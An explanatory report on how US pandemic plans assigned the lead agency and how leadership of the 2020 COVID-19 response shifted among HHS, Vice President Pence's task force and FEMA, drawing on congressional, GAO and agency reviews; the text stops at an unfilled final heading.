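# Lead agencies in pandemic plans and who ran the COVID-19 response

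## What it means to lead an emergency response

Governments that plan for emergencies usually name a lead agency to direct or coordinate their response. For pandemics, US planners had chosen the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the federal health ministry, which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). President Donald Trump kept to that choice when he declared a nationwide emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. He wrote to the officials concerned that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), best known for its work after hurricanes and floods, would organise aid "subject to" the role of HHS as "the lead Federal agency". FEMA (2020) described HHS in the same terms in a press release that day. Six days later, FEMA had become the lead agency.

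It is hard to say exactly what FEMA took over, because the agency has described its role in two ways. In the timeline of its 2021 review, *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, FEMA takes over "the lead for the federal response". On the web page that introduces the review, its role is the much narrower "lead for federal operations coordination". According to *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US Congress, HHS continued to lead the public health side of the response, and a White House task force oversaw both agencies.

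### The first months of COVID-19

- 31 December 2019: the World Health Organization (WHO) notes several cases of viral pneumonia in Wuhan, China.
- 7 January 2020: China attributes the outbreak to a new coronavirus.
- 20 January: the United States records its first case (FEMA dates the confirmation to the 21st).
- 23 January: the Chinese authorities lock down Wuhan.
- 30 January: WHO declares a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, its formal alarm for a threat that crosses borders.
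- 31 January: the US health secretary, Alex Azar, declares a public health emergency.
- 11 March: WHO characterises the outbreak as a pandemic.
- 13 March: Trump declares a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, the law that releases FEMA's money and help.
- 19 March: FEMA takes over the lead from HHS.
- 23 March: the UK government decides on a legally enforced order to stay at home.
- 29 March: the United States has the most confirmed cases in the world, 103,321.

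### Four jobs under one title

Leading an emergency response involves at least four jobs: deciding policy, coordinating departments, running operations and speaking to the public. Policy decisions include whether to close schools and who gets scarce ventilators. Coordination keeps the transport ministry, for example, from undoing what the health ministry has done. In a pandemic, operations include buying masks, flying them in and staffing test sites. These categories are this report's own and are used to compare cases.

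Official lists cut the work up differently. The main American one is in Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), which President Barack Obama signed in 2016 for large incidents that fall outside the Stafford Act. Robert Roller, a FEMA planning chief writing in a personal capacity in Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, sets out what a lead agency must do under it:

- appoint a senior official to carry out the role;
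- decide which agencies need to take part, and how closely they must work together;
- develop objectives, priorities and plans;
- identify the gaps that the response should fill;
- coordinate strategy and its execution with states, tribes, companies and charities;
- keep reports on the incident moving;
- act as principal spokesperson.

Most of this work is coordination. Speaking to the public is explicitly included, but policy appears only in the line about objectives and priorities. That fits the wider American system, in which the president leads the federal effort in any type of incident under the National Response Framework, the government's general guide to emergencies.

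Several agencies and officials shared the work of leading the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, and each could claim with some justification to be in the lead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, names HHS and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as leaders of the response. White House staff coordinated it, and the CDC worked with states and localities to get vaccine out and inform the public. Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary, was the spokesperson at first, until the Senate confirmed a health secretary.

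Splitting the jobs is normal, and a president or prime minister will always keep some of the first job. According to Roller, the trouble in 2009 was that Napolitano spoke for the response but its officials did not report to her. The official review later recorded coordination problems caused by the unclear chain of command.

### What a lead clause can specify

A law or plan may assign the lead in one sentence or in several pages. The passage can settle six things but usually settles only some of them.

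- The trigger, meaning the event that puts the lead in charge. In a 2003 directive known as HSPD-5, Bush gave the homeland security secretary the management of a domestic incident on any of four conditions: another federal agency asks for help; state and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for it; more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved; or the president orders it. Almost any large incident meets the third condition, COVID-19 included. But no homeland security secretary has taken overall charge of a major incident outside the department's core work since 2009, Roller writes, so a trigger on paper does not fire by itself.
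- The named body. This can be one agency, or a different one for each line of work. The White House (2016) took the second course for serious cyber incidents in a directive called PPD-41. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads the response to the attacker, DHS leads on the systems under attack, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support, as Federal Times (2016) reported. Some leads attach to an office-holder: in FEMA's *Glossary and Acronyms* (2008) the Attorney General has the lead for criminal investigations of terrorism.
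- Legal powers over others. By statute the health secretary "shall lead all Federal public health and medical response" to a public health emergency. Those words cover hospitals and vaccines, and it is hard to stretch them to schools or airlines. The Stafford Act goes further in one respect. The president may direct any federal agency to use its powers and resources in support of the states, with or without repaying it, and presidents have delegated that authority to FEMA.
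- Money. A Stafford Act declaration opens the Disaster Relief Fund, from which FEMA had spent about $90 billion on the pandemic by the end of 2021, as Lee and colleagues report. Without a declaration, agencies have to arrange repayment among themselves. FEMA's review recommended a funding plan that would make clear which agency pays for which part of a response.
- The handover. PPD-44 governs the period before a Stafford Act declaration and contains no rule for what becomes of the first lead agency afterwards. FEMA found that people kept using the title after the declaration, and that this caused misunderstandings.
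- The end. A lead that rests on a declared emergency can last as long as somebody keeps renewing the declaration. HHS renewed the one of January 2020 several times.

### Coordination and command

The word "lead" can mean either coordinating other agencies or commanding them. An agency with a duty to coordinate must bring the others together, pass on information and get them to agree on a plan, while an agency with a power to command can give them orders. Much of the confusion in this field arises because people assume a lead agency can command when the law only requires it to coordinate.

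FEMA ordinarily coordinates. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2018) describes the agency's role as helping and coordinating federal resources, "not to be in the lead or take command". The mayor leads in the town, the governor in the state, and the president in the federal government. The service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) calls FEMA a sort of "concierge" to the resources of the federal government.

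Departments in Washington have much the same relationship to one another. The laws that give each its emergency powers usually also prevent one cabinet secretary from directing the work of another. The directives on lead roles don't change this. Under HSPD-5, the other departments keep their authorities and must "cooperate" with the homeland security secretary. Under PPD-41, agencies in a cyber emergency form a joint group for "unity of effort", but each keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise.

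The well-known exception is the mission assignment. After a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA can issue another federal department what is in effect a work order for a specific task and pay for it from the Disaster Relief Fund. This is much closer to command, but it applies only to federal agencies and gives FEMA no authority over governors.

In his letter of 13 March, Trump told FEMA's administrator to "coordinate and direct other Federal agencies" in providing Stafford Act aid, but left HHS the title of lead agency. HHS had its own powers over the health response, but FEMA now had the means to order other departments to act and to pay them for it. Such an arrangement can work if the two agencies agree, but if they disagree, the lead agency has little power to overrule the other.

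The response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had two federal leads on the ground with overlapping roles, one reporting to the homeland security secretary and the other to the president. In Domestic Preparedness, Roller writes that the official review counted the conflict between the two roles as a significant contributor to the loss of life, but he doesn't explain how it contributed. Congress criticised the overlap, and the programme that had created the post reporting to the secretary ended soon afterwards.

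### Why governments name a lead in advance

Leadership roles need to be settled before a pandemic because time is short once it starts. GAO examined the US pandemic plans in 2007 and noted that the first actions may help limit the spread of an influenza virus, so leaders who are still working out their roles can do real damage. HHS and DHS shared the lead at that point, and nobody had explained how their roles would fit together over a long period and in many places at once.

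Preparation is the other reason, and here COVID-19 supplies something close to a test, because the agency that ended up in the lead was one that the planners had not chosen. FEMA's review found that its regional pandemic plans either did not exist or took no account of what each jurisdiction could and could not do. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the agency had no strategic guidance clearly outlining the roles and responsibilities it used to lead the federal response, and that its decision to press on without updating its written guidance and plans hindered coordination. An agency that does not expect to lead has little reason to write such things. (The inspector general was auditing FEMA alone, so the finding is no evidence that HHS, which did expect to lead, would have managed better.)

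Naming a lead agency in a plan does little, however, if nobody has rehearsed the role. In 2007 GAO asked the two departments to run rigorous exercises on their shared leadership, and it later closed the recommendation as not implemented. Many of the people with duties under PPD-44 could not even look them up, because the government at first gave the directive to only a small group of departments and agencies, although it was unclassified. As late as February 2022, the researchers who advise Congress on FEMA had not been able to review it.

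### The ministry that knows the subject, or the centre

The lead in an emergency usually goes to one of two kinds of body. One is the ministry that knows the subject, such as HHS in the US pandemic plans or the UK's "lead government departments", each of which is responsible for particular risks. The other is a central body close to the president or prime minister, such as the White House staff or the British Cabinet Office.

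The ministry has the specialists and usually the legal authority too. Roller thinks federal officials concluded from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the decade after them that it helps to have one agency and one accountable cabinet secretary in charge, but that making the homeland security secretary the default leader had not worked. In Roller's view, they therefore decided that the role should go to whichever agency has the most statutory authority over the type of incident. PPD-44 is based on that idea.

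The best statement of the opposite case comes from Hallett (2024), the judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. In *Module 1*, she argues that a health ministry, whatever its expertise, lacks the authority to settle disputes between departments and has its everyday work to do besides. If it decided that the country needed health security infrastructure at the border, for example, it would have to direct the Home Office to build it, and the foreign and trade ministries might reasonably disagree. If it wanted large payments to households and businesses, the Treasury might have reasonable fiscal objections. The Cabinet Office can settle such disputes because it acts with the prime minister's authority. Hallett limits the argument to "whole-system" emergencies, which affect all of government and society at once, and her recommendation concerns preparing for them.

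Because of that limit, the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Roller has in mind incidents for which one agency has most of the relevant legal powers, and Hallett those for which no agency does. A pandemic can begin as the first kind, with a few patients and a laboratory test, and become the second within weeks, so a government that picks either design needs a way to move to the other. The centre also has a weakness, because it can order a hospital plan but still needs the health ministry to write one.

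FEMA fits neither design very well. It has been part of DHS since 2003 and lacks the standing of a president's own office, and unlike HHS, it is not a ministry with its own subject. It specializes in coordinating the response to any kind of disaster. Deanne Criswell, who later ran the agency, said this is why presidents keep calling on it for emergencies outside the Stafford Act.

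## Whom the US plans named before 2020

American planners agreed well before 2020 that HHS would lead in a pandemic, but they differed on the scope of its role. The laws put HHS in charge of the public health and medical response, while some plans put it in charge of the whole federal response. The difference hardly matters in a small outbreak, but it matters a lot once schools close and supply chains fail.

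Acts of Congress have the most authority here, followed by presidential directives and then the frameworks and plans that departments write to carry them out.

### What Congress had decided

The basic text is section 2801 of the Public Health Service Act, which gives the health secretary the lead only for the federal public health and medical response. It appears in the U.S. Code under a broader, all-hazards heading, *National All-Hazards Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies* (2008). Congress adopted that heading in December 2006 to replace an older one about bioterrorism and other health emergencies.

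After Hurricane Katrina, Congress also created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. Both the official and the office are called ASPR. Under the U.S. Code's *Coordination of preparedness for and response to all-hazards public health emergencies* (2018), the president appoints the assistant secretary with the Senate's consent, and the appointee reports to the health secretary as "principal advisor" on these emergencies. The assistant secretary may also have to organise other departments.

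The Stafford Act gives FEMA its money and its means of assigning work to other agencies, but officials weren't sure that it covered epidemics. The president can declare an "emergency", which the act defines broadly, or a "major disaster", whose definition doesn't explicitly mention pandemics. In the one precedent, in 2000, the president declared emergencies in New York and New Jersey over West Nile virus, and the CDC, not FEMA, served as lead federal agency, as Lee and colleagues note. A declaration could therefore make FEMA's help available while leaving the health agencies in the lead.

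### What presidents had ordered

Three presidents had signed directives on which agency should lead, and nobody had reconciled them. Under Bush's HSPD-5, the homeland security secretary managed domestic incidents that met certain conditions, which almost any pandemic would meet. Obama's PPD-44 allowed for a different lead agency when there was no Stafford Act declaration. According to a footnote in FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plans* (2017), federal roles in the incident must also be unclear. In a pandemic without a declaration, an official could cite HSPD-5 to argue that DHS should lead, or PPD-44 to argue for HHS.

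In 2018, Trump issued the National Biodefense Strategy and a memorandum that made the health secretary chair of the structure for implementing it. That job is different from running the response to an outbreak, but the White House cited the strategy when it made Alex Azar, the health secretary, head of its coronavirus task force in January 2020.

### The framework and the plans under it

The National Response Framework sorts federal help into "emergency support functions", each with its own lead agency. HHS coordinates the eighth, public health and medical services (ESF-8). This role closely matches section 2801, and it means that any authority HHS has over the other functions must come from elsewhere.

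The 2017 annex sets out how the federal government would organise itself for a biological incident. It assumes that HHS would be the lead federal agency, and a table lists the lead for each type of incident. HHS leads on human disease inside the United States, whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. The State Department and HHS share the lead on a natural outbreak abroad that might reach the country, and the FBI handles the criminal side of an attack. By this table, COVID-19 was a shared responsibility while it was still overseas and HHS's responsibility once it arrived. However, a note under the table says that FEMA "may be called upon to lead" or to help with coordination in complex incidents. The note doesn't specify who would decide this or on what grounds.

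The annex also makes HHS responsible for coordinating the federal response, but a few lines later it has the homeland security secretary coordinate federal resources, through FEMA, whenever HSPD-5 requires it. The planners called a single federal spokesperson critical but allowed that person to come from HHS, DHS, the White House National Security Council, a state or local government, or "elsewhere".

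The document was just as flexible about the Unified Coordination Group, a team drawn from the main agencies to set common objectives and identify gaps in the response. An HHS official might head the group, with a deputy from FEMA or another agency. It could be based at HHS, the CDC or FEMA, or there could be several groups at once. This flexibility is reasonable in a document that had to cover anthrax in the mail as well as influenza, but it left HHS to design the structure of a pandemic response after the pandemic had begun.

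FEMA's Pandemic Crisis Action Plan of January 2018 applied these arrangements to a pandemic. HHS would again lead, and FEMA would coordinate support for the broader response. FEMA later acknowledged, in a passage that Lee and colleagues quote, that the plan did not provide for FEMA leading a response under the Stafford Act. The plan also did not provide for FEMA managing medical supplies for the states.

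HHS adapted the plan for COVID-19 in a version dated 13 March 2020, the day Trump declared an emergency. Under it, HHS could ask FEMA to help coordinate the overall federal response while HHS continued to lead the health side. If the virus spread widely, or the president made a Stafford Act declaration, a Unified Coordination Group might have to assemble at FEMA's national coordination centre. Lee and colleagues read this as leaving room for HHS and FEMA to lead together. The plan did not make FEMA the overall lead, but the president did so within a week.

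### ASPR and the CDC

Within HHS, the secretary delegated leadership of the health and medical function to ASPR, according to FEMA's 2017 annex. The assistant secretary consulted other agencies and then decided when an outbreak needed a response beyond HHS. The assistant secretary also convened the department's senior officials in a Disaster Leadership Group. The office sent medical teams to disasters and funded vaccine and drug development.

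The CDC was responsible for the scientific work. Its staff defined cases, looked for the source of exposure, confirmed laboratory results and wrote guidance for hospitals. They also handled quarantine at ports of entry and gave health advice to the public. Very roughly, ASPR organised the response, while the CDC studied the disease and worked out how to slow it.

The division was less clear in practice. ASPR carried out the secretary's responsibilities for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, in collaboration with the CDC, which also distributed vaccines and drugs. ASPR could hand public communication to the CDC but would expect to be consulted. Each had its own operations centre. State and local health departments normally dealt with the CDC, so they had good reason to call it in an emergency, even though ASPR was formally in charge.

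### Crimson Contagion

HHS tested these arrangements in 2019 in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika, officials wanted to practice for incidents that FEMA would not lead. They held a discussion exercise inside HHS in January, another with Chicago and Illinois in April, and a seminar for federal agencies in May. The main exercise ran from 13 to 16 August. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) gives the scenario and findings.

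In the scenario, tourists in China fell ill with a new strain of H7N9 avian influenza and carried it home by air. The first US case was in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later, when the disease was spreading through US cities, the health secretary had declared a public health emergency and WHO had declared a pandemic. The stockpiled vaccine did not match the virus and could serve only as a first, priming dose. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

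The exercise involved some 19 federal departments and agencies, the National Security Council, 12 states, 15 tribal governments, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals, and more than 100 private health organisations. More than 35 operations centres opened for it.

**Who was in charge.** Senior officials had agreed at an earlier exercise that HHS would be the lead federal agency, and those at the May seminar confirmed it. Yet before August HHS was still hearing two main interpretations of what they had agreed. In one, HHS alone led the federal response. In the other, HHS led on health and FEMA led on everything else that the pandemic disrupted. The players used the split version, and it caused trouble:

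- Officials had decided in May that HHS would write a single briefing for the National Security Council. On the second day FEMA sent one too, in its usual format and with some different information.
- FEMA asked HHS what support other departments should give the states outside the health field. Many of these questions went unanswered before the exercise ended.
- The National Security Council called a virtual meeting on 15 August, which 24 of the 29 invited agencies joined. Participants were unsure whether HHS or FEMA was the lead, and which of the two would be sending them tasks.
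- States could not tell which parts of HHS were leading on what. Several wanted to copy the federal structure, but nobody had told them what it was.

The two agencies got on well. Their operational leaders met on the first day and sketched how a response would work with FEMA in support. The need for this sketch supports HHS's finding that neither the annex nor the 2018 plan adequately set out the federal structure for a response led by HHS.

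**Legal authority.** HHS found no statute that let it direct other departments. Under PPD-44 it could be called the lead agency, but it could not assign tasks to other departments or fund them, as FEMA does in a disaster. The Public Health Service Act allows an agreement to put non-military emergency medical assets under the secretary's operational control. Declaring a public health emergency adds little. One power it makes available is deploying military trauma teams, which are no use against influenza. The Economy Act, which lets agencies buy services from one another, looked more promising, but HHS would have needed the money and could not use the act to obtain anything it had no authority to do or buy itself.

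Participants estimated that making the vaccine would cost $6.2 billion, and that antiviral drugs, protective equipment and syringes would cost several billion more. HHS concluded that it would need over $10 billion as soon as anyone identified such a virus, far more than it had. The planners had already recorded in the 2017 annex that HHS had no dedicated response fund and that its Public Health Emergency Fund was empty. Congress had put no new money into that fund since 1999, according to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. HHS would have to ask for a special appropriation, which could take two months or more to arrive, while other countries bought up the masks.

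HHS designed and ran the exercise and wrote the report, so it had an interest in concluding that it needed more power and money. The exercise itself also created some of the confusion. HHS concedes that by day 47 of a real pandemic, officials would probably have worked out who belonged on which conference call. The findings on money are more reliable because the 2017 annex and the Senate investigation independently support them.

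HHS recommended that a task force rewrite the annex and the 2018 plan, and that the National Security Council consider a working group to reconcile PPD-44 with HSPD-5. HHS had a draft of its report, the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), by October. The final version came out in January 2020, the same month as the first US COVID-19 case.

### Unclear, or clear and inadequate?

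The plans clearly named HHS as the expected lead in a pandemic. The suggestion that FEMA might be called on instead appears only in a note under a table. But the scope of HHS's role was unclear, and experienced officials could read the same documents and reach two different understandings of its job. The Senate committee's staff list conflicting authorities and overlapping roles among the problems that earlier health crises had exposed and that governments had not fixed for years.

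Clearer wording would not have been enough, though. Even if the annex had explicitly put HHS in charge of the entire federal response, HHS would have had no way to assign tasks to other departments, such as transport, and no money to pay them. Under the split version, HHS and FEMA would each lead part of the response, and only the White House could settle a dispute between them. These problems may explain the vague wording. The planners who gave HHS the lead title knew that FEMA had the fund and the national network, so they had reason to keep a place for FEMA in the text.

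The best defence of the plans is that the law already provided a remedy. If the president made a Stafford Act declaration, HHS could keep the lead while FEMA assigned the tasks and paid for them, much as the CDC had kept the lead in the response to West Nile virus. The annex describes how tasks would then go through FEMA's coordination centres, and FEMA had had a policy on emergency assistance in an influenza pandemic since 2009. But the planners treated a declaration as a remote possibility. HHS concluded from the exercise that a nationwide declaration was unlikely, and Trump made one two months after the report came out.

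The law was therefore somewhat better than HHS believed, but the plans were worse, because they gave HHS the lead without settling how it could use FEMA's powers and money. Without those, HHS could lead little beyond the health response.

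## How the US lead changed hands from January to June 2020

In the seven weeks after 29 January 2020, the lead on the federal response passed from HHS to Vice President Mike Pence and then to FEMA. Part of it went back to HHS in June. Each change moved only some of the four jobs of a lead.

| Date | Basis | Deciding policy | Coordinating departments | Running operations | Speaking to the public |
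|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | White House announcement citing the National Biodefense Strategy | White House Coronavirus Task Force, chaired by Azar | The task force, through the National Security Council | HHS | HHS |
| 31 January | Public health emergency under the Public Health Service Act | No change | No change | HHS, by law for the health response | No change |
| 26 February | The president's general leadership of federal responses | The task force, under Pence | Pence's office | HHS | Pence's office |
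| 13 March | Stafford Act emergency | No change | Pence's office, with FEMA for Stafford Act aid | HHS as lead agency, FEMA for aid to the states | No change |
| 18–19 March | Instructions from Trump and Pence, with the Stafford Act in force | No change | Pence's office, with FEMA for operations | FEMA, with HHS leading on health | FEMA and HHS, subject to approval by Pence's office |
| 20 March | National Response Framework and the plans under it | The task force, with a new Unified Coordination Group deciding on scarce supplies | No change | FEMA, through the group | No change |
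| 15 June | Reorganisation by FEMA and HHS | No change | HHS for the former operational task forces | HHS for testing, supplies and similar work, with FEMA still supporting the states | No change |

### HHS in the chair

At first, the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for security matters, coordinated the response. From 14 January it held daily meetings of officials at assistant secretary level. Kyle McGowan, then the CDC's chief of staff, later told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that everyone knew this structure, in which career officials worked on a problem and sent recommendations upwards. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, thought the officials at these meetings were too junior for a growing epidemic. On 29 January the White House announced a task force of twelve senior officials, chaired by Azar.

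Azar had less power as chairman than the title suggests. He told the committee that a White House official always ran the task force, because he could not command other cabinet secretaries. The White House had also left Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, off the original list of members, although his office was supposed to organise the health response. Azar called the omission inadvertent. FEMA was not on the task force either.

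McGowan thought the discussions got worse under HHS, because officials now heard about decisions others had already made. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's principal deputy director, remembered the early February meetings as being about repatriation, airports and upset members of Congress. She said it was hard to turn the discussion to supplies or ways of slowing the spread.

Azar's declaration of a public health emergency on 31 January added little to what HHS could do or spend. An internal planning document of 12 February listed what HHS still had to do, including finding funds for the response and signing agreements to pay other departments for their help. The CDC had not yet found a way to support the states financially.

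HHS was also short of people. ASPR had about 800 staff and FEMA about 20,000, by Kadlec's count, and each ASPR regional office had four to six people, compared with 150 or more in each of FEMA's. HHS asked FEMA for help in early February, and on February 10 FEMA sent a planning team under Josh Dozor, one of its senior response officials. Kevin Yeskey, Kadlec's deputy, said HHS wanted FEMA's help because HHS had little experience coordinating other departments.

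### Bringing Americans home

HHS had trouble deciding who led even among its own agencies. In January and February the government flew about 1,100 citizens home from Wuhan and the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship docked in Japan, and quarantined them at five military sites. The State Department was responsible until the planes landed. After that, three parts of HHS were involved. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) had the lead role in repatriation, the CDC oversaw quarantine, and ASPR found and serviced the quarantine sites.

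GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) is the main account of what went wrong. When the first flight from Wuhan reached March Air Reserve Base in California, it was unclear which agency was in charge. Officials from the State Department, the CDC and ACF told GAO it was ASPR, but ASPR's officials said they were there only to support the other HHS agencies. Staff wore protective equipment inconsistently, and one HHS official told people to take it off because it created "bad optics". HHS issued a quarantine order late, after one passenger had tried to leave.

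HHS had repatriation plans, but its agencies disagreed about whether the flights from Wuhan were a repatriation. The department's lawyers decided that they were an "evacuation and quarantine", which put the CDC in charge and ruled out using the repatriation programme's money. The CDC says nobody told it about this decision. A plan that assigns the lead by type of event can't settle who leads when the agencies disagree about the type, and HHS had never held an exercise in which the question might have come up.

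The CDC and ASPR quarreled openly over whether *Diamond Princess* passengers who had tested positive should fly with those who had not. Leaders at ASPR and the State Department chose to fly everyone together. State Department officials told GAO that the CDC's leaders had approved this, but according to other reports, the CDC expressed serious concern. Kadlec told the Senate committee that he almost "came to blows" with a senior CDC official over who was making operational decisions.

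GAO recommended that HHS write plans that settle these roles and then test the plans in exercises. Both recommendations were still open in January 2026. ACF had published new plans in October 2024, and the CDC had agreed to its part in them. But ACF maintained that ASPR had no role in emergency repatriations, and it had not shown GAO that ASPR agreed.

### The Vice President takes over

Trump announced on 26 February that Pence would lead the response. Officials gave the Senate committee several reasons. Joe Grogan, who ran the White House Domestic Policy Council, said the virus was going to affect all of American life and that Pence, a former governor, understood what governors would want. Olivia Troye, an adviser to Pence, said the White House was worried about mixed messages and wanted full control of the messaging. Kadlec said Trump had lost confidence in Azar because of the CDC's failures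 in testing and containment. These reasons could all be true. Azar himself said he supported the idea of a full-time coordinator in the White House.

The handover was abrupt. Azar learned of it that evening from the White House chief of staff, Kadlec learned shortly before the press conference, and Daniel Jernigan, a senior CDC official, learned from the media. Troye, the only person on Pence's staff who had been following the virus every day, had about three hours' notice. Azar said at the press conference that he was still chairman of the task force, although Pence now led it.

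On 2 March HHS put Kadlec in charge of its own response. He read about it in *Politico* about two hours before the department sent its email. Then Pence's chief of staff asked Troye to keep him out of task force meetings. Troye gave the committee no definite reason, but recalled that Kadlec had been vocal about the national stockpile running out and about how to distribute supplies fairly. Kadlec was therefore absent from the meetings where the White House set policy.

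Officials' opinions of the new arrangement depended a good deal on their positions. Pete Gaynor, FEMA's administrator, valued hearing directly from Pence what he wanted, and said the response would have failed under the original HHS-led plan. McGowan said CDC staff came to work each day not knowing who was in charge of reporting upwards. Larry Kerr, another official the committee interviewed, had understood who was providing information while everything was at HHS, but under Pence he received instructions without the context he needed to carry them out. Still, Kerr thought the pandemic had outgrown what HHS could do alone. He objected to how decisions reached the people below the task force, a problem that moving the lead to the White House had made worse.

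### From the declaration to the transfer

After the Stafford Act declaration of 13 March, people in government were unsure what it meant for HHS to remain the lead agency. David Bibo, a senior FEMA response official, told the Senate committee that with both the Stafford Act and the health emergency laws in use, somebody had to decide which agency would be "first among equals". He called the days from 13 to 18 March "a stormy period". States were sending FEMA requests they had already made to HHS, and nobody had yet reconciled the two sets. By then FEMA had more than 50 people working at HHS. In Gaynor's view, HHS was "treading water" and every day needed some capability it lacked.

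Gaynor went to the White House three times on 18 March. In the Situation Room he briefed Pence, Azar, the president's son-in-law Jared Kushner and several health officials on what FEMA and its coordination centre could handle. The White House soon asked him back, and Trump told him to "take over" and lead the operational coordination of the response. After he returned to FEMA, the White House called him in a third time to discuss logistics. At that meeting Pence told him to lead the response. Gaynor asked whether FEMA would be supporting HHS and was told that FEMA was now in the lead.

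Gaynor remembered Trump's instruction as narrower than Pence's. The difference may explain why FEMA has published two descriptions of its role, although Gaynor was recalling the day more than a year later.

FEMA's staff were divided. Some thought the agency should stay in a supporting role, as Gaynor had expected it to. FEMA's leaders met their counterparts from HHS at a whiteboard and moved HHS's response teams one by one into a new structure. Dozor described "reorganizing the government in two hours" as surreal. HHS staff had joined FEMA's operations centre by that evening. On 19 March Trump told the governors by video conference that FEMA was in charge.

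Many of the people working on the response did not hear about the change. Staff in the operations centre told FEMA's reviewers that nobody had properly explained it. Some still relied on the 13 March announcement, in which HHS was the lead, and knew nothing of Gaynor's conversations or the call with governors. But senior managers said the lines of authority were clear. As with Pence's appointment, people close to the decision understood it much better than those who had to carry it out.

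FEMA had also been less central to the response than its new role would suggest. Gaynor had not been on the task force before the transfer. Lee and colleagues report that FEMA declined an invitation to testify to a House subcommittee on the federal response, replying that there was not much it could tell them. On 4 March, FEMA reported that it was not preparing for a Stafford Act declaration. According to its later review, Gaynor set three priorities that same day, one of which was leading federal operations on behalf of the task force. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the one FEMA made at the time is better evidence of what it expected.

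### Who decided after 19 March

FEMA and HHS created the Unified Coordination Group on 20 March to make operational decisions, especially about scarce medical supplies. FEMA lists four members: its own administrator, the ASPR (Kadlec), the assistant secretary for health (Brett Giroir) and Jernigan for the CDC. FEMA says it led the group, though the other three members on its list came from HHS. GAO's accounts from summer 2020 omit Giroir. The group met daily until 2 June. It asked states to exhaust their own supply sources first, examined their requests in detail and sometimes proposed alternatives.

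Azar was not one of them. On the day the group began, he texted Kadlec to suggest sending a surge of protective equipment to New York City, because 90 per cent of new cases were in New York State. "But not my call," he added. In a second message, he said that he would now offer ideas and clear obstacles, but that nothing he said was an order and everything was subject to FEMA's processes. Kadlec reported to Azar but now had a vote on a question that Azar believed he could no longer decide.

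The stockpile went on distributing equipment by population. Over March, New York received about a fifth of the surgical masks it requested, and New Jersey received less than 5 per cent of the N95 respirators it requested. North Dakota asked for nothing and received over 73,000 respirators. On 19 April, the government decided to allocate by need instead, the same day that the stockpile sent out the last of the protective equipment it held for the states. Allocation by population had begun before the transfer of the lead and continued for a month after it. Azar told the committee that allocation had been FEMA's responsibility. His texts are consistent with this, though he had an interest in saying so.

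FEMA officials told the committee that HHS had kept the lead on all public health matters. Dozor went further, saying that HHS always had the lead, "both in spirit and in operations". This is legally correct for health, because the Public Health Service Act had not changed, but it fits the first days after the transfer less well. Yeskey said that FEMA had started deciding on its own where to send medical resources, and that his office did not think FEMA had the skills to do so. HHS responded by setting up a panel with FEMA and the Defense Department, after which things moved quickly. Choosing which hospitals get masks takes both medical and logistical judgement, so it is unclear who should choose under a rule that HHS leads on health and FEMA on operations.

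### The supply team around Jared Kushner

No pandemic plan had provided for a White House task force led by the Vice President, and Kushner's team complicated matters further by working both with the task force and within it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the team included about two dozen employees of Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey, the investment firm Insight and other companies. They volunteered to help find medical supplies.

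The *New York Times* investigated Jared Kushner's volunteer team that spring. Its article, which ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *How Jared Kushner's Volunteer Force Led a Fumbling Hunt for Medical Supplies* (2020), said federal officials who had spent years on emergency plans were "layered over" by Kushner's allies. KFF Health News' *How Inexperienced Volunteers Tapped by Kushner Added to Confusion, Chaos* includes one of the newspaper's examples. Jeffrey Hendricks, a South Carolina doctor with manufacturing contacts in China, offered FEMA a lead on millions of masks, but the offer went to the volunteers instead of FEMA's experienced buyers. The volunteers were also often told to prioritize tips from Trump's political allies.

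Administration officials defended the team, saying that people used to making deals could quickly pick out the few good offers from the many bad ones, and that FEMA and the other agencies were not equipped for the job. An ABC News report carried by Good Morning America quoted Kushner as saying that the government was acting very quickly and doing things it didn't normally do. The report also covered a complaint to the House oversight committee about the volunteers, and one of the volunteers confirmed its details.

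The most visible project was Project Airbridge, which grew out of a White House meeting on 29 March. Sherwood and Lee explained in Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington* that medical distributors bought supplies overseas, mainly in China, and the government flew them to the United States free of charge. The distributors had to sell half of each order in government-designated hotspots and could sell the rest as they liked. FEMA counted 249 flights and more than 1.7 billion items by the end of June, and said that air freight had cut delivery time from 30–45 days to about five. These figures show that the supplies moved quickly, but not whether they went to the places that needed them most. Sherwood and Lee could not establish who was getting the supplies or at what price.

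Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to FEMA, citing press reports that Kushner was bypassing the procedures meant to ensure fair treatment of states' requests, and that officials had to favour people who could reach him by phone. FEMA's own review gives some independent support to the broader claim that the White House bypassed normal channels. Managers told the reviewers that the supply and data teams often took orders from the White House task force, either in addition to orders from the head of FEMA's operations centre or without going through that person. Senior leaders disagreed and believed the centre had been included.

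### Whether the transfer helped

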